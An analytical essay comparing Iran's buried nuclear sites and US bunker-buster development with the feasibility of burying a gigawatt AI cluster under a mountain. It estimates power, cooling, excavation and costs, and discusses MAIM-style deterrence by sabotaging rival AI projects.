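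Testing uses up suitable rock. In 2015 the US Army Corps of Engineers found that years of explosions had fractured the granite at an older White Sands site, and that there was no undamaged granite next to it. Broken rock is easier to penetrate, so a test there could make the weapon look better than it is. The military now has a newer site in undamaged granite.

The Air Force has also started work on the GBU-76/B, or Next Generation Penetrator, to succeed the MOP. In early September 2025, the engineering firm Applied Research Associates announced a two-year contract to design and prototype the bomb, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force awards contract to prototype next-gen bunker buster bomb* (2025). Boeing will develop the tail kit that steers it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force taps ARA, Boeing team for next-gen bunker buster prototype* (2025) reports that the partners will build reduced-scale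 and full-scale prototypes for an undisclosed price.

The GBU-76 may not go much deeper than the MOP. The Air Force wants the prototype to show "equivalent or better MOP performance", according to TWZ's *Next Generation Penetrator Bomb Slated To Replace MOP Has Been Designated GBU-76*. The Air Force has described a warhead of about 22,000 pounds, compared with about 27,000 for the MOP. By Young's equation, the lighter warhead would penetrate about 14% less deeply at the same width and speed. A smaller bomb would still have advantages, particularly for the new B-21 bomber, which the Air Force expects to carry only one MOP at a time.

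A faster bomb could make up the difference, and the Air Force has raised the possibility of adding a rocket. Scientific American's estimate of the MOP's energy implies that it lands at about 350 metres per second. To double its depth in the same rock, it would have to land at about 680 metres per second, with nearly four times the energy, and survive that impact in granite. If NPR's figure of 7.9 metres for rock is right, doubling the depth would still get the bomb less than 16 metres down, leaving a large gap.

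The Air Force also plans to improve accuracy and timing. It wants the new bomb to navigate when an enemy jams GPS, and it is upgrading the MOP's tail kit and fuze. It is also building another test target but has said little about it. The improvements would help most against a shaft or a shallow tunnel. TWZ expects the deepest sites will still require a nuclear weapon, and the United States is developing a new one for that purpose.

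### Five months of threats

Trump began threatening Pickaxe publicly in July 2026, after the ceasefire collapsed. He told a radio host that it was a possible target for "a nice big fat shot right near the front door". On 21 July he said in the Oval Office that the United States would hit the area "pretty soon" and "very heavily". On 4 September he said the United States might attack "very soon", and five days later he mentioned "a little movement at the site".

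Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, replied on 4 November in *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) that the mountain's depth and geology put it beyond the reach of available weapons. Trump said on 10 November that the United States might have to strike it. By 26 November he had made the threat conditional, saying that if the United States resumed attacks, it "would absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain, but we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). He did not announce a decision to resume attacks.

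Neither Israel nor the United States bombed Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025 or in the main fighting of 2026, and no report of an air strike there had appeared by 4 December 2026. The Institute has mentioned rumours that the site was attacked in some other way during the 2025 war, and could not rule this out.

The rock is not the only likely reason Pickaxe has not been struck. The Institute thinks the attackers may have left it alone in June 2025 because it was not yet operating. Ben-Yishai (2026) argues in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that an attack would need proof of nuclear activity, a new supply of bunker-busters, and planning accurate to within metres. An unfinished site gives the attacker less to destroy and little reason to use scarce bombs. The mountain's protection will face a harder test if Iran puts something valuable there and the United States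 knows it.

Trump's remark about the front door describes an attack that needs no deep penetration. CSIS suggests that the Pentagon might use cruise missiles to collapse the entrances, as at Isfahan. TWZ adds that MOPs could hit the shallower tunnels leading to the halls, if the United States knew their routes, and that later strikes could stop crews from reopening them. The goal in both cases would be functional defeat.

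Nobody outside Iran seems to know whether Pickaxe has ventilation shafts like the ones the United States attacked at Fordow. Iran could avoid that weakness by bringing air in through the tunnel entrances, but the plant would then depend even more on a few openings visible to satellites.

Diplomacy has not stopped the work either. Under the memorandum of 17 June 2026, Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". CSIS found that construction at Pickaxe continued at a high rate, and FDD calls this a violation. Iran's own nuclear chief announced the project as a centrifuge plant, which would make it hard for Iran to argue that a building with no nuclear activity is outside the programme.

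### Digging speed against bomb development

Iran's tunnels and the American bombs have taken similar lengths of time:

| Project | Start | Stage reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow | Work resumed in 2006 | Enriching in December 2011 | About 5 years |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Late 2020 | Tunnels nearly complete in September 2025; probably unable to enrich in September 2026 | Nearly 6 years so far |
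| MOP | 2004 | First deliveries in September 2011 | About 7 years |
| GBU-76/B | Contract announced in September 2025 | Prototype work due to end in September 2028; no date for service | At least 3 years |

Extra depth is much easier to add while the tunnels are still under construction. On a slope that rises one metre in three, a level tunnel gains 30 metres of rock overhead by going 90 metres further in. If the tunnel is six metres square, digging that extra length produces about 3,200 cubic metres of rock, or a few hundred truckloads. To reach 30 metres deeper, an attacker's bomb would have to penetrate 1.5 times as deep as the MOP's highest advertised depth, or nearly five times as deep as NPR's calculation for rock.

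Costs are harder to compare because Iran has published no figure for Pickaxe. The first 20 MOPs cost nearly $16 million each, so the twelve that fell on Fordow would have cost about $190 million at that price, excluding development. Jeanloz's judgement that digging is cheaper than penetrating is very likely right for the extra metres of depth, but a complete underground plant also needs lining, power, ventilation and guarded entrances.

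The attacker's one advantage over time is that bombs improve while a finished hall stays at the same depth. That advantage may be small, since even after years of upgrades to the MOP, the planners of the Fordow strike still aimed at shafts that Iran had dug.

Even if Iran digs faster than the bomb improves, it still has to turn the tunnels into a working plant. Pickaxe has taken longer than Fordow did after work resumed there, and everything Iran installs has to arrive by road under constant observation. The Institute notes that Iran would also have to check imported equipment for sabotage. An attacker can use those years to map the tunnels or strike the entrances with weapons it already has.

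Iran can respond by digging in more places. In December 2025 it began work on another complex near Mount Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Isfahan and Pickaxe, according to an analysis by the Institute reported in 24h's *Lộ diện căn cứ ngầm bí ẩn của Iran* (2026). The first tunnel appeared in April 2026, and at least four portals were in use by 24 November. The Institute calls the pace unusually fast and cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, thinks it may be a missile base, which would fit its layout. Opening a portal takes much less time than finishing a plant, but the United States still has another set of tunnels to study at each new site, and studying Fordow took its two specialists about 15 years.

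## An AI cluster under a mountain: power, heat, space and time

The chips of a large AI cluster would fit easily inside a mountain, but supplying their electricity and removing their heat would be far harder. The largest clusters now use about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), more than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. Fordow probably used less than one megawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), last updated on 6 November, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW and Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns, at about 946 MW, so a one-gigawatt cluster is a realistic example.

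Epoch AI, a research group, estimates these figures from chip counts or from the cooling equipment visible at each site. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other losses add 20 to 40% to peak demand, so a one-gigawatt cluster needs a supply of 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts.

### Fordow's electrical load

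*Iran's Centrifuges* (Iran Watch, 2025) counts 2,786 centrifuges at Fordow in late May 2025. At Goldston's figure for an IR-6 cascade, they could have done about 9,700 SWU a year. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) estimates 7,345 SWU a year for the 2,264 machines enriching there in February 2025. Adding the 522 idle IR-6s at 5 SWU a year each gives nearly 10,000, which agrees well with the first estimate.

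The energy needed per SWU is much less certain. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours for modern commercial plants, about half of Whitaker's general figure. Iran's machines are smaller and cruder. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) assumes that a Pakistani P-2 centrifuge draws 200 watts and produces 5 SWU a year, close to the output of an IR-6. That is about 350 kilowatt-hours per SWU. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) estimates that a typical plant uses about 160 watts per square metre of floor area.

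| Basis of the estimate | Fordow's load | Fordows in one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association, 40–50 kWh per SWU | about 50 kW | about 20,000 |
| Whitaker, 100 kWh per SWU | about 110 kW | about 9,000 |
| Habib, 200 W for each of 2,786 machines | about 560 kW | about 1,800 |
| Wood and colleagues, 160 W/m² over 5,000 m² | about 800 kW | about 1,250 |

The two higher estimates are probably closer to the truth, because they come from machines like Iran's or allow for the rest of the building. If Fordow used half a megawatt, a reasonable middle figure, the cluster would need 2,000 times as much electricity. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 10,000 or more.

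### Air, water and rock

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a one-gigawatt cluster is also a one-gigawatt heater. Air or water has to carry that heat out of the mountain, and the flow needed follows from a simple formula:

flow = heat / (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg and absorbs only 18 kilojoules when it warms by 15 degrees. Removing a gigawatt of heat would therefore take about 55,000 cubic metres of air every second. Air moving at 10 metres per second through a tunnel six metres square delivers 360 cubic metres a second, so the cluster would need about 150 tunnels to bring air in and another 150 to let it out. Doubling the air speed would halve the number of tunnels, but the fans would need at least four times the power.

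Water holds far more heat than air in the same volume. If it warmed by 10 degrees, 24 cubic metres a second would be enough, about the flow of a small river. Three pipes two metres wide could bring it in at 2.5 metres per second and three more could take it out, all in one or two tunnels. Many AI chips already use liquid cooling, and coils inside the hall can transfer heat from the air to the same water. A buried cluster would almost certainly use water, so its air shafts would only have to provide fresh air for people and clear smoke. Cooling it with air would require hundreds of openings like the two groups of shafts that the United States bombed at Fordow.

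The rock can't absorb the heat for long. One day's output would warm about 2 million cubic metres of granite by 20 degrees if the heat spread evenly. But granite conducts heat slowly, so warmth travels only about a third of a metre into it in a day and about six metres in a year. After a year, a wall kept 20 degrees warmer than the surrounding rock would absorb only five or six watts per square metre, so the cluster would need about 180 square kilometres of wall.

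Fordow is small enough for the surrounding rock to help cool it. If its tunnels have about 20,000 square metres of wall, floor and roof, the rock could absorb around 100 kilowatts. That would be all of the plant's heat at the lower estimates, or about a fifth if the plant produced half a megawatt. The water chillers that inspectors saw in 2009 could easily have removed the rest.

| | Fordow, at 0.5 MW | One-gigawatt cluster | Ratio |
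|---|---|---|---|
| Air, warmed by 15 degrees | 28 m³ a second | 55,000 m³ a second | 2,000 |
| Or water, warmed by 10 degrees | 12 litres a second | 24 m³ a second | 2,000 |
| Diesel to run for a day | 3 m³ | 6,000 m³ | 2,000 |
| Floor area | 5,000 m² | about 77,000 m² | 15 |
| Excavated rock | about 30,000 m³ | about 750,000 m³ | 25 |

The diesel figures assume that generators turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. One road tanker could keep Fordow running for more than a week, while the cluster would need about 200 tankers a day. The last two rows depend on how closely the operator can pack the racks.

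### What would still show on the surface

Once the warm water leaves the mountain, it has to be cooled. Dry coolers blow outside air over the pipes, so they need the same 55,000 cubic metres of air a second as before, but large banks of fans move it in the open. Evaporating water takes less space but would use about 35,000 cubic metres of water a day, roughly 14 Olympic swimming pools, a serious demand in a dry region such as the one around Qom.

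Either kind of plant would be hard to hide. Wood and colleagues judge that a centrifuge plant's 160 watts per square metre is impossible to detect by infrared imaging, compared with 10,000 watts per square metre for the old gaseous diffusion plants. A gigawatt released from 10 hectares of coolers would also come to 10,000 watts per square metre. To bring that down to the level of a centrifuge plant, the operator would have to spread the coolers over more than six square kilometres. These figures are only a rough guide to visibility from a satellite, because visibility also depends on how warm the surfaces get, and moving air carries much of the heat away.

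An observer may be able to estimate a site's power without infrared. Epoch AI often does so from ordinary pictures of the cooling equipment. Its *Satellite Explorer* marks the substation, on-site power, backup power and cooling at a CoreWeave data centre in Norway that uses only 42 MW. Burying such a site would hide the main building, and the substation too if the operator moved the transformers underground. The coolers and power lines would remain visible, and an analyst could still use the coolers to estimate the amount of computing inside the mountain.

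### Lefdal and the fjord

Seawater can replace most of this equipment, as it does at Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast. Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* describes its main level as 14 "streets" of servers joined by a 300-metre avenue. Pumps bring in fjord water at 8 °C, and heat exchangers use it to cool a separate circuit of fresh water. According to BeBeez, the main level has 12 exchangers of 7.5 MW each, enough to remove 90 MW. The example cluster would need about 133 of them.

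Cooling this way takes little extra electricity. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives Lefdal a power usage effectiveness of 1.15, which means the whole site uses 15% more electricity than its computers do. Lefdal also uses no fresh water for cooling. An underwater intake and outlet would be much less conspicuous than a field of fans, but they would still be fixed points outside the mountain.

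A large enough river can also absorb the heat. A river carrying 100 cubic metres a second would warm by 2.4 degrees, and infrared images could show the warm stretch downstream. A stream carrying 10 cubic metres a second would warm by 24 degrees, which no operator could sustain in summer. The best sites are therefore mountains beside deep, cold water. Fordow is far inland in dry country, so an AI cluster there would have to rely on coolers in the open.

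Lefdal also shows how far the industry is from a buried gigawatt. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* says the site opened in 2017 and could eventually use up to 200 MW, with 120,000 square metres of floor in 75 halls. When an investment fund agreed to take it over in 2020, 10 MW was in operation, according to Computer Weekly. Capacity (2023) reported in April that a new connection to the regional grid had raised the available power from 20 to 80 MW. The company hopes for 120 MW in 2027 and 200 MW later, according to Ground News' *Need more power to grow hoping for 120 MW in 2027* (2026). The current 80 MW is 8% of the example cluster's power, and 200 MW would be 20%.

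Growth at the mine depended on customers and the grid rather than on excavating more space, because the mine had plenty of empty halls throughout those years.

For the expansion, Lefdal's owners built the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* quotes Mats Andersson, the company's marketing chief, as saying the main reason was to keep out people, drones and "other unfriendly activity". This avoids Iran's mistake at Natanz, where the substation was exposed, but the 132-kilovolt connection still has to reach the mountain from outside.

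Other companies have buried data centres on a similar or smaller scale. Fafo's *Datasenternæringen i Norge* (2026) lists Green Mountain beside Lefdal among the Norwegian operators that rent out space. Green Mountain started in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. It cools that site, which uses some tens of megawatts, with fjord water. In Guizhou, in south-west China, Tencent has dug more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels into a hill and says the site can hold about 300,000 servers. At 300 to 500 watts each, they would need 90 to 150 MW. All of these operators wanted security, cheap cooling or both, which are much less strict requirements than surviving a bomb like the MOP.

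### Racks, halls and rock

A current Nvidia rack, a cabinet with 72 of the company's AI chips, uses about 130 kilowatts, so one gigawatt would power about 7,700 racks. Denser racks are coming, and Lefdal Mine Datacenter already advertises cooling for more than 300 kilowatts per rack. At 300 kilowatts each, a one-gigawatt cluster would need only about 3,300 racks.

Suppose each rack needs 10 square metres of floor, including the aisles, pumps and electrical gear around it. The halls would then cover about 77,000 square metres with current racks, or 33,000 with the denser ones. If the halls are six metres high, builders would have to dig out 200,000 to 460,000 cubic metres of rock. Access tunnels, pipes, transformers and batteries might add another 300,000, for a total of roughly 500,000 to 750,000 cubic metres.

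The figure of 10 square metres is the weakest of these assumptions. Lefdal's layout works out at 600 square metres of floor per megawatt, nearly eight times what this assumption implies. Its designers planned for many customers with ordinary servers, private suites and cages, so a cluster built for one owner should be far more compact. But an operator who needed Lefdal's spacing would have to dig out several million cubic metres.

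A gigawatt of AI chips in current racks would take up about 15 times Fordow's floor area, but only three-quarters of the area of the underground plant at Natanz. The halls Iran built at Natanz are therefore large enough for such a cluster, but they are under shallow cover and lack the power and cooling it would need.

The width of such a complex would also be a problem under a mountain. Engineers must leave thick pillars of rock between halls to hold up the roof. If the pillars are as wide as the halls, 77,000 square metres of floor spreads over about 150,000 square metres, or nearly 400 metres in each direction. Beneath a slope that rises one metre for every three, the outer edge would have about 130 metres less rock above it than the inner edge. To give every hall the same protection, the builders would have to start much further into the mountain or stack the halls in layers.

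### How long it takes to dig, and what it costs

Norway and Singapore have both dug large caverns in hard rock for civilian use. Norway blasted an ice rink into a hillside at Gjøvik for the 1994 Winter Olympics, removing about 140,000 cubic metres of rock between 1991 and 1993. Singapore removed about 3.5 million cubic metres between 2007 and 2014 for the Jurong Rock Caverns, an underground oil store. At Singapore's average rate of half a million cubic metres a year, the cluster's caverns would take a year to 18 months to dig.

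Reaching that rate depends on how many places the crews can dig at once. In a single tunnel six metres square, they might blast and clear 250 cubic metres a day, so 750,000 cubic metres would take eight years. Working at ten tunnel faces would cut that to ten months. But crews can open ten faces only after they have driven the access tunnels, and all the waste rock has to leave through the portals. At ten cubic metres of solid rock per load, that is 75,000 truckloads, or about a hundred a day for two years.

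A builder with experienced contractors and plenty of equipment could therefore realistically finish the digging in two to three years. Iran took nearly five years to bring the tunnels at Pickaxe close to completion. Installing pipes, cables and racks would add time, although crews could start fitting out the first halls while others were still digging.

Excavation would be a small part of the total cost. The Gjøvik hall cost about $20 million, or $140 per cubic metre removed, and Singapore spent about 950 million Singapore dollars on its caverns, which was over US$200 per cubic metre at the time. Prices have risen since, so this estimate assumes $500 per cubic metre. Removing 750,000 cubic metres would then cost $375 million.

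Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) estimates a capital cost of $3.5 billion for 92 MW of computing at a surface site in northern Norway. At that rate, a gigawatt would cost about $38 billion, and excavation would add 1%. Even if blast doors, heavy linings and military standards made the caverns ten times as expensive, excavation and fortification together would add 10%.

Reusing an old mine may save money. Andersson told Capacity that Lefdal spends 40 to 50% of what an above-ground data centre costs to build. Andersson has a commercial interest in this comparison, which depends on someone else having already dug the halls.

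### The service life of the chips

Time is a more serious problem, because AI chips become outdated much faster than tunnels. Companies usually write the chips off over five or six years, and better ones appear well before then. The CoreWeave site in Norway draws 42 MW and has the computing power of 51,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that Epoch AI uses for comparison. Epoch AI projects that Narvik will have the computing power of 265,000 H100s and draw 92 MW, which is 2.4 times as much computing per megawatt.

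A builder can avoid part of this problem by ordering the chips last, so that they don't age while crews dig, but the programme would still go without the cluster for those years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the leading data centres had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in mid-2024, and Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.4 million in 2026, a 14-fold increase in about two years. If a government spent three years digging for a cluster of today's size, its rivals could easily have something much larger by the time it finished.

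The cavern looks better over a longer period because it could last for decades while the owner replaced the racks every few years, just as Iran planned to replace Fordow's IR-1s with IR-6s in the same halls. Replacing 7,700 racks over five years would require bringing in about four a day. Each new generation would do more computing with the same gigawatt. But the pipes and cables would limit the site to about that much power, and adding more would require more tunnels, another cooling plant and another grid connection.

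### Burying only the chips

Because the chips are the most expensive part of the cluster, an owner might put only them under the mountain and leave the power and cooling equipment outside. That would protect most of the investment from physical destruction but do very little against functional defeat, because the cluster could not run without the equipment outside.

A power cut is less dangerous to chips than to centrifuges, because chips have no rotors to crash. If the operators regularly save the state of a training run, they lose only the work since the last save and can resume when the power returns. A cooling failure while the power stays on is more urgent. A 1.5-tonne rack that draws 130 kilowatts would warm by about ten degrees a minute, and its chips would overheat sooner, so automatic controls have to cut the power within seconds.

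Cold water stored inside the mountain could give the operators more time. Ten minutes' supply would fill about 14,000 cubic metres, which is practical. A day's supply would fill 2 million, nearly three times the volume of everything else in the complex. Ice would reduce that to about 280,000, because melting absorbs so much heat, but would still need a very large extra cavern. Fordow could store a day's cooling in a tank ten metres on each side. An isolated centrifuge plant could plausibly keep working for weeks on stored fuel and water, while a gigawatt cluster would have to shut down almost at once.

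Current building plans do not shrink the equipment outside the mountain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, has tracked more than 350 proposed campuses of over 100 MW. Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest are AI sites whose developers intend to build and run their own power plants, separate from the public grid. A buried cluster with its own plant would not depend on distant power lines, but it would need a gigawatt power station and its fuel supply near the mountain.

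### Dividing the cluster among smaller halls

An owner could also split the cluster into, say, ten halls of 100 MW under different mountains. Each hall would need about 770 racks, 2.4 cubic metres of cooling water a second and 75,000 cubic metres of excavation, only two and a half times Fordow's volume. An attacker would have to find and disable ten sets of pipes, cables and coolers instead of one. The total power and heat would be the same, and ten sites would probably cost more to build than one large one.

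Halls can work together even when they are kilometres apart. A signal takes about five millionths of a second to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so it crosses 10 kilometres in about a twentieth of a millisecond. That is slow compared with the links inside a rack, but a training run can keep the most frequent exchanges within each hall and send only combined results between halls. The fibre must still carry a lot of data, and it gives each site one more connection to the outside. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* usually counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of one another as a single data centre, whether or not a network links them.

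Smaller sites are somewhat easier to hide. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find, although it has identified the 42 MW site in Norway in detail. A 100 MW hall would still use 200 times as much electricity as Fordow. To reduce each site's use to Fordow's level, the owner would have to divide the cluster among about 2,000 sites with four racks each.

### A reactor inside the mountain

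A nuclear reactor in the mountain would remove the need for power lines and daily fuel deliveries, since it can run for a year or more between refuellings. It would also about triple the heat that has to be removed. A typical power reactor turns only a third of its heat into electricity, so a plant that generates one gigawatt of electricity also produces about two gigawatts of waste heat. The chips then turn the electricity into heat as well. Removing all three gigawatts from the mountain would take about 72 cubic metres of water a second instead of 24.

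It is possible to run a nuclear reactor inside a mountain. The Soviet Union did so with plutonium-producing reactors at what is now Zheleznogorsk, in Siberia, and cooled them with water from the Yenisei, one of the world's largest rivers. But the reactors depended on the river, just as Lefdal depends on its fjord. An attacker who blocked the cooling water would stop both the power supply and the chips, and a reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. The owner would have replaced a vulnerable power line with a serious risk of a nuclear accident. A nuclear plant would also probably take longer to build than the caverns.

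### Burying only the weights

The model is the easiest part to protect. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Including the data needed to resume a training run might make the file about eight times as large. A drive in storage uses no electricity and gives off no heat, so it could stay behind a sealed tunnel entrance for as long as the uranium at Isfahan could.

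A mountain adds little to this protection, because an owner can keep copies in several ordinary vaults, and an attacker would have to find every one. Each copy gives a thief another chance to steal the model, so the owner has to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of loss.

A government that saves a model's weights still needs chips and power to run them. Half a megawatt, about what Fordow needed, would run roughly four current racks, with 288 chips in total. That might be enough to run several copies of a large model, and a government could bury such a site as easily as Iran buried its centrifuges. But four racks would be too slow to train a successor, since a run that takes the full cluster one month would take them about 160 years.

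## Whether attacks would delay a buried AI programme

The main reason to bury an AI cluster as deep as Fordow would be fear of an attack by a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for expecting such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Critics doubted that rivals could see, reach or stop such a project, and Iran's buried sites provide some evidence on each point.

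### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone possessed it might quickly develop weapons that no rival could resist, perhaps even ones that overcame a nuclear deterrent. Other states could not rely on its promise to behave well, and would also have to fear that it might lose control of the system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, concludes that rivals would threaten to sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it was complete.

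They think the most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They treat this as a red line. For the threat to work, rivals must be able to detect and disable the project, and its owner must believe they would. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious responses that gives the other side chances to back down.

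Burial matters to their argument because they say AI data centres are "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground". Heat does make burial harder, because it would have to be removed from the mountain. Size may be less of an obstacle than they suggest, since experienced builders could probably dig the halls for a one-gigawatt cluster in two to three years, at a small fraction of the cluster's cost.

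Three months after the bombing of Fordow, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They prefer this comparison to one with nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM would stop a project before its owner could use the result.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts rough probabilities on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three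 happen.

Delaney lists hardened underground data centres as one reason the United States might refuse to back down. Such data centres would also make a six-month delay less likely. If burial halved both 60% estimates, the overall probability would fall to about 6%.

### Seeing the project and judging its purpose

Iran's opponents discovered Natanz and Fordow before either plant had started enriching. But they could not tell what a tunnel was for just by seeing it. Intelligence services watched Fordow for years before they were confident that it was a centrifuge plant. Satellites have photographed Pickaxe Mountain since construction began, but the American and Israeli governments still describe its contents differently.

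A buried gigawatt cluster would be easier to find than Fordow because of its power supply and cooling equipment. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that underground sites could allow AI development in relative secrecy. That is plausible for small sites, but much less plausible for a gigawatt cluster, which would give off as much heat as a large power station.

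A rival would find it much harder to learn what the chips were doing. A cluster can serve ordinary customers or run AI systems that design their successors, and it looks the same from above either way. Centrifuges can change purpose too, but inspectors can detect the change from particles in a sample, as they did when Fordow briefly enriched uranium to 83.7%. An AI cluster leaves no such particles, so a rival would need spies, hackers or inspectors with access to the computers.

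Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most AI companies is very lax, so well-resourced states can learn a lot. But a government worried enough to build inside a mountain would probably improve its computer security too.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the development of advanced AI, published one of the more detailed critiques, *Refining MAIM* (2025). According to the paper, general improvements in a model can also make it better at AI research. Developers struggle to predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A programme could therefore approach the red line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

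Iran's enrichment programme advanced in much the same way, and had been producing uranium enriched to 60% for four years before Israel and the United States bombed its plants. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threshold can still deter. Iran's record offers some support for this, since Iran is not known to have produced a stock of 90% uranium, and fear of attack may be one reason. But inspectors can measure whether uranium has reached 90%, and nobody has an equivalent measure for automated AI research.

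MIRI also finds circular reasoning in the proposal. Rivals are supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The strikes on Iran made inspection harder, and no inspector has since returned to the bombed sites. An attack on an AI project could likewise end any access the attacker had.

MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can observe a research programme. But a red line there would block many useful AI systems along with the dangerous ones.

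### Reaching the cluster and confirming the damage

Iran's mountains made its buried halls hard to reach but did not protect everything the halls depended on. This favours the argument made by Hendrycks and his co-authors, because a gigawatt cluster depends on equipment outside the rock far more than a centrifuge plant does.

The attackers of Iran also had advantages that China and the United States could not expect against each other. Israel had spent nine days weakening Iran's air defences before the American bombers arrived, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither China nor the United States could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

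Delaney notes, however, that computing power is currently very centralised. An attacker might need to disable only a few sites to slow a programme that relied on them. That may not stay true for long, because the threat of attack gives the owner a reason to spread computing power across more sites.

Burying a site does not protect it from software sabotage. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, but MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI expects AI hardware to be harder to disable completely, because different organisations run different machines and can switch them off once they notice an attack. Developers also track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts it.

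An attacker would probably find it easier to tell whether a cluster had stopped than whether Fordow's centrifuges were broken. A working gigawatt cluster has to release its heat, so idle coolers would be strong evidence that it had stopped working. But idle coolers would not show whether the chips had survived or the owner had moved the work elsewhere. In Iran, uncertainty about surviving equipment and uranium has lasted since the first attack.

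To make a shutdown last, the attacker would have to keep watching the site and be ready to strike again. Iran probably regained access to the Isfahan tunnels within about a week, and the twelve bombs used at Fordow were a large part of the American stock. Each further strike between nuclear powers would carry a new risk of war.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran's retaliation in 2026 showed how long even drones could keep data centres out of service. On 2 March, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone had damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, by landing near it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes a statement in which AWS listed structural damage, disrupted power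 and water damage from fighting the fires. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because Amazon supported the US military.

These were ordinary commercial data centres on the surface. To protect against the loss of one data centre, AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. This works well against a local fire or power failure. But Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that the attack impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which strained the backup systems.

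AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain on 23 March, after drone activity nearby. It did not say whether its buildings had been directly damaged, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

Recovery took much longer than early reports suggested. Fox Business had reported that it could take "at least a day", while Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted AWS as expecting it to be "prolonged". On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the three zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two.

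The length of the outage is a poor estimate of how long a government would need to rebuild an important AI cluster, because the war made repairs risky and Amazon could serve customers from other parts of the world. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026. A company with that much money and no urgent need for a particular site may reasonably build elsewhere, while a government with only one cluster could not.

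AWS said it could not restore resources and data "hosted exclusively" in the affected zone, so customers who had kept a copy elsewhere still had their data. They lost local computing capacity but could rent replacement capacity in another region. AP reported that the disruption remained localised, although Kahn (2026) found that it affected banking and payments.

In response to the attacks, the Emirates is considering dispersing the planned Stargate UAE campus, a five-gigawatt AI project, and building some of the sites underground, BolNews reported, citing a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. It is also considering blast-resistant concrete and interceptors for drones and missiles. Protecting a hall against drones is much easier than protecting it against the MOP, so these sites would not need to be as deep as Fordow. Their power and cooling would still need protection, and five gigawatts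 would require five times as much of both as the cluster in the previous calculations.

### What survives: uranium and model weights

Iran could not make a backup of its 60% enriched uranium. To use it after an attack, Iran had to reach the containers and move them to working centrifuges.

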